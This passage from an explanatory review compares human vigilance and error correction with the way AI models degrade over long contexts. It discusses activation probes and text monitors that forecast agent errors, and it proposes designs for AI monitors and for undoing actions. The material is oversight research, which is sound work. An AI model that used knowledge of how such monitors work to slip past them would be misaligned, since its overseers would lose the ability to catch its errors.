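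- The best possible text rule may be one that nobody can build, since it might have to reproduce much of the model's own computation. Gao points out that a real text classifier may not be able to learn f from the same data or with the same computing power.
- Neither the text nor the activations reveal which tokens the software will later pick at random. Each new token becomes part of O, so the best possible forecast may change as the run goes on.

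A probe's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation. When Gao saved the activations of one layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, single requests did not take measurably longer, and batches of eight took 0.067% longer. The text monitor needed a second model twice as large as the first.

The proof also affects what a successful probe can show. Gao distinguishes between showing that activations contain a signal, that they improve on a specified text monitor, and that an alarm works at a fixed threshold. Of the four settings in the audit, two met the second standard and none met the third. A probe that clearly beats a text monitor is not evidence of a hidden intention, because a better monitor reading the same text might have made the same forecast.

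### Errors over long contexts

Since a model's weights stay the same during a run, any drift must come from the growing text. Researchers have found that longer texts lead to more errors.

Input length is itself one cause of worse performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, coding and question answering. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. A similar drop occurred when the evidence came immediately before the question.

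*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every model was less accurate on the longer ones. DeepSeek V3.1, the most accurate model at 128,000 tokens, fell from 95.5% to 90.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell by 28 percentage points. Llama's rate of fabricated answers about things not in the documents rose from 42% to 54%.

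A model's own mistakes are another cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a design close to that of a human attention experiment. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

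All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake by turn 15. Mistakes would accumulate even at a constant rate, so this alone does not show a drift. If each turn succeeds with probability p, half of the runs contain a mistake after

ln 0.5 / ln p

turns, which is about 69 turns for p = 0.99. Reaching that point within 15 turns implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

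To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained only correct answers, accuracy was still below its starting level, but this effect of length almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. When the history contained wrong answers, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this further drop self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

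Researchers who suspect that something in the text causes a model's errors can change the text and run the model again. They can't run the same experiment on a person, because they can't replace someone's memory of the last 100 trials, so neuroscientists mostly have to infer causes from recordings.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns from the text reduced the effect, but telling them to check their answers did not fully remove it. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tasks, including WebShop and ALFWorld.

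The damage may not affect every part of a task equally. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measured several components of a simple repetitive task in the same runs, including a counter that the model wrote down and read back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the run harmed the counter far more than it harmed the processing of each item. A general loss of attention would probably have harmed both.

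### Where the likeness to fatigue ends

Some researchers describe the decline over long texts as fatigue. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, calculate a Fatigue Index after every token:

index = 0.40 × A + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D.

Each part lies between 0 and 1. A rises as the model gives less attention to the prompt, where "attention" means the weights a layer gives to earlier tokens. E rises when the model's uncertainty about the next token leaves its normal range. D rises as the activation moves away from its value at the end of the prompt.

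The index identified severely repetitive responses with an AUROC of about 0.98, but this is weak evidence of anything like human fatigue. No response was longer than 120 tokens, and the index rose sharply within the first five. The attention part had an AUROC of 0.31, meaning it tended to be lower for severely repetitive responses than for others. The index over the first 20 tokens correlated with repetition at only about 0.4, compared with more than 0.8 over the full response, so it is much better at detecting repetition than at forecasting it. Marwah and colleagues describe the term "fatigue" as an analogy and warn against taking it literally.

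*Chatsparent* (2026), a demonstration program, uses the same kinds of signal to trigger changes in how a model writes its answer. The paper reports better results on questions that combine several facts. Such changes can be useful whether or not "fatigue" is a good name for the problem.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) borrows a hypothesis from research on human vigilance, but describes the decline in people's vigilance as attentional and physiological, with "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor". This is a strong objection to claims that people and models share a mechanism, because a model applies the same weights and the same number of layers to every token, so nothing in it tires. However, "stateless" is misleading for a long run, because the accumulated text affects every later step.

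People and models also need different remedies. A break relieves mental fatigue in people, according to *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*. A pause has no effect on a model, but removing part of the text it is processing can help immediately.

People and models also respond to errors differently. According to Vidal and colleagues, an error first briefly distracts a person, which can make the next response worse. If there is enough time before the next trial, the person then becomes more cautious, responding more slowly and making fewer errors. In a model that does not reason before answering, a mistake in the text makes further mistakes more likely.

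Another contrast Sinha and colleagues draw is that people usually get better at a task with practice, though this depends on the task. In the moving-dots experiment in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people missed fewer targets over time when targets were frequent, but more when they were rare. Psychologists attribute such declines to depleted mental resources or boredom, neither of which has a clear counterpart in a model.

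The useful lessons come largely from statistics rather than neuroscience, and the lessons about method don't depend on any likeness between brains and models. The sepsis monitor, for example, showed the same problem with late alarms without any brain recordings. The human literature is still useful as a warning, because several signals that seemed general disappeared or reversed in a new task.

### Detecting and correcting errors quickly

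Human errors are easier to detect just after they happen than to predict, and people correct them quickly. In one experiment reviewed by Vidal and colleagues, people corrected a wrong keypress after 179 milliseconds on average, whereas a correct response to a new stimulus took 382 milliseconds. The muscle activity for the correction began about 110 milliseconds after the error.

Detecting an error quickly helps only if the system allows it to be corrected. Vidal and colleagues describe a 1985 railway accident near Flaujac, France. A traffic controller sent a train onto a single-track line before a delayed train from the other direction had arrived. The controller noticed the mistake almost immediately but had no way to contact the driver, and 35 people died in the collision.

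In brain–machine interfaces, undoing detected errors can reduce mistakes even when the detector is imperfect. In one of the cursor experiments reviewed by Chavarriaga and colleagues, the computer undid a move whenever it detected a response to an error in the person's EEG. For two people, this reduced the share of wrong moves from about 30% to less than 9%, although the detector was right only about 80% of the time.

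Even such an imperfect detector can remove most of the errors. Suppose 30 out of 100 moves are wrong, and the detector correctly classifies 80% of the wrong moves and 80% of the correct ones. It then undoes 24 wrong moves and 14 correct ones. Of the 62 moves that remain, six are wrong, or about 10%. The person has to repeat the 38 undone moves, which is acceptable for a cursor.

Other experiments showed smaller gains. With 13 people and a similar interface, accuracy rose from about 70% to 80%. An early test of an interface for spelling words showed little or no improvement for two people, but in a later test with 12 people, writing speed rose by 40%.

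The error signals are also more stable than the signals that precede errors. Classifiers worked as well several months after calibration as at the start. When six people watched a cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot, the timing of the signals differed across the three, but their size and general shape did not.

Monitors of AI models show a similar gap between detecting mistakes and forecasting them, as the probes for repetition loops did. Once a mistake is in the text, a monitor can use it as evidence.

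Undoing an agent's action is riskier than undoing a person's cursor move. A person whose correct move is undone still wants to reach the same target, but an agent may abandon a correct answer, as often happened in the experiments of Vasudev and colleagues.

### Acting on forecasts of human lapses

Researchers have acted on forecasts of human lapses in real time, but mostly to train or study attention. In one experiment, 16 people in an fMRI scanner looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene, and had to attend to either the face or the scene. They were to press a key for a common type of image and not press it for a rare type. In an earlier session, they had wrongly pressed for about 30% of the rare images.

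A classifier used the scans to identify, with 78% accuracy, whether a person was attending to faces or scenes. Whenever attention seemed to slip, the computer made the task harder by fading the image the person was supposed to attend to. Making it easier might have rewarded the lapse. The aim was to help people notice their lapses rather than to prevent each error.

People performed better after one session, even without the feedback. A control group of 16 people, who saw pictures that changed according to someone else's brain activity, did not improve reliably. The difference between the groups was modest (p = 0.04). Feedback based on response times instead of brain scans had no clear advantage over the same kind of control.

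Response times can still identify moments of poor attention. In one experiment reviewed by Shelat and colleagues, people took a surprise memory test when the average of their last three response times was more than one standard deviation faster or slower than usual. They remembered fewer items after unusually fast responses, which are a sign of inattention in this task. In an earlier version of the experiment, individual response times had almost no correlation with memory, so this rule for timing the tests probably worked because it selected extreme moments.

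*Value-driven attentional capture prevents commission errors in real time* used a similar trigger to test whether a distractor that people had learned to notice could bring their attention back to the task. As the title indicates, the distractor prevented some wrong presses. Shelat and colleagues list validating countermeasures among the field's next steps. The review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes electrical stimulation that responds to brain rhythms as still in development as a way to improve attention and reduce errors.

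Research on emergency braking comes closer to a practical warning system, but it involves predicting a correct action rather than an error. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reviews two studies by Haufe and colleagues, one in a driving simulator and one on a real road. From about 0.2 to 1 second after the brake lights of the car ahead came on, emergency braking could be identified better from brain, muscle and pedal signals combined than from pedal signals alone. In the simulator, the researchers estimated that a simple detector would save about 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres of braking distance at 100 kilometres per hour.

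The review also warns that such signals don't always match the final decision, since a driver may prepare to brake and then steer around the obstacle. *EEG-Based Detection of Braking Intention Under Different Car Driving Conditions* notes that the earlier experiments did not expose drivers to stress, heavy workload or fatigue, all of which can affect or delay braking.

### Design choices for AI monitors

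A monitor for long runs should start with the length of the text and the number of earlier mistakes in it. Software can often measure both without reading activations, for example by logging failed commands to count mistakes. A probe is worth adding only if it improves on a forecast based on these two measures.

When a model's accuracy falls during a long run, shortening or cleaning up the text is a better response than pausing. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* recommends having the model recite the relevant evidence before it answers. This approach also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that restarts helped most when the new run could see the earlier code but not the earlier reasoning.

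The information ceiling supports the two-stage design of McKenzie and colleagues, in which a probe passes doubtful cases to a stronger monitor. The probe may deserve more weight if the stronger monitor lacks access to part of the model's input.

Developers can use an uncertain forecast to prepare for an error instead of interrupting the run. A high predicted risk of error could make the software save a copy of the agent's files, check each command more closely or move the work to an isolated environment. These steps do little harm if the forecast is wrong. If a second check then finds an actual mistake, the software can undo the action. That check has to come before payments, messages and other actions that the software can't undo, even when the predicted risk is low.

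Developers should also test the intervention that follows an alarm against a control like the one in the brain-scan experiment. They could run the same intervention at times copied from alarms in other runs. If it helps just as much at those times, the benefit comes from the intervention and not from the forecast.
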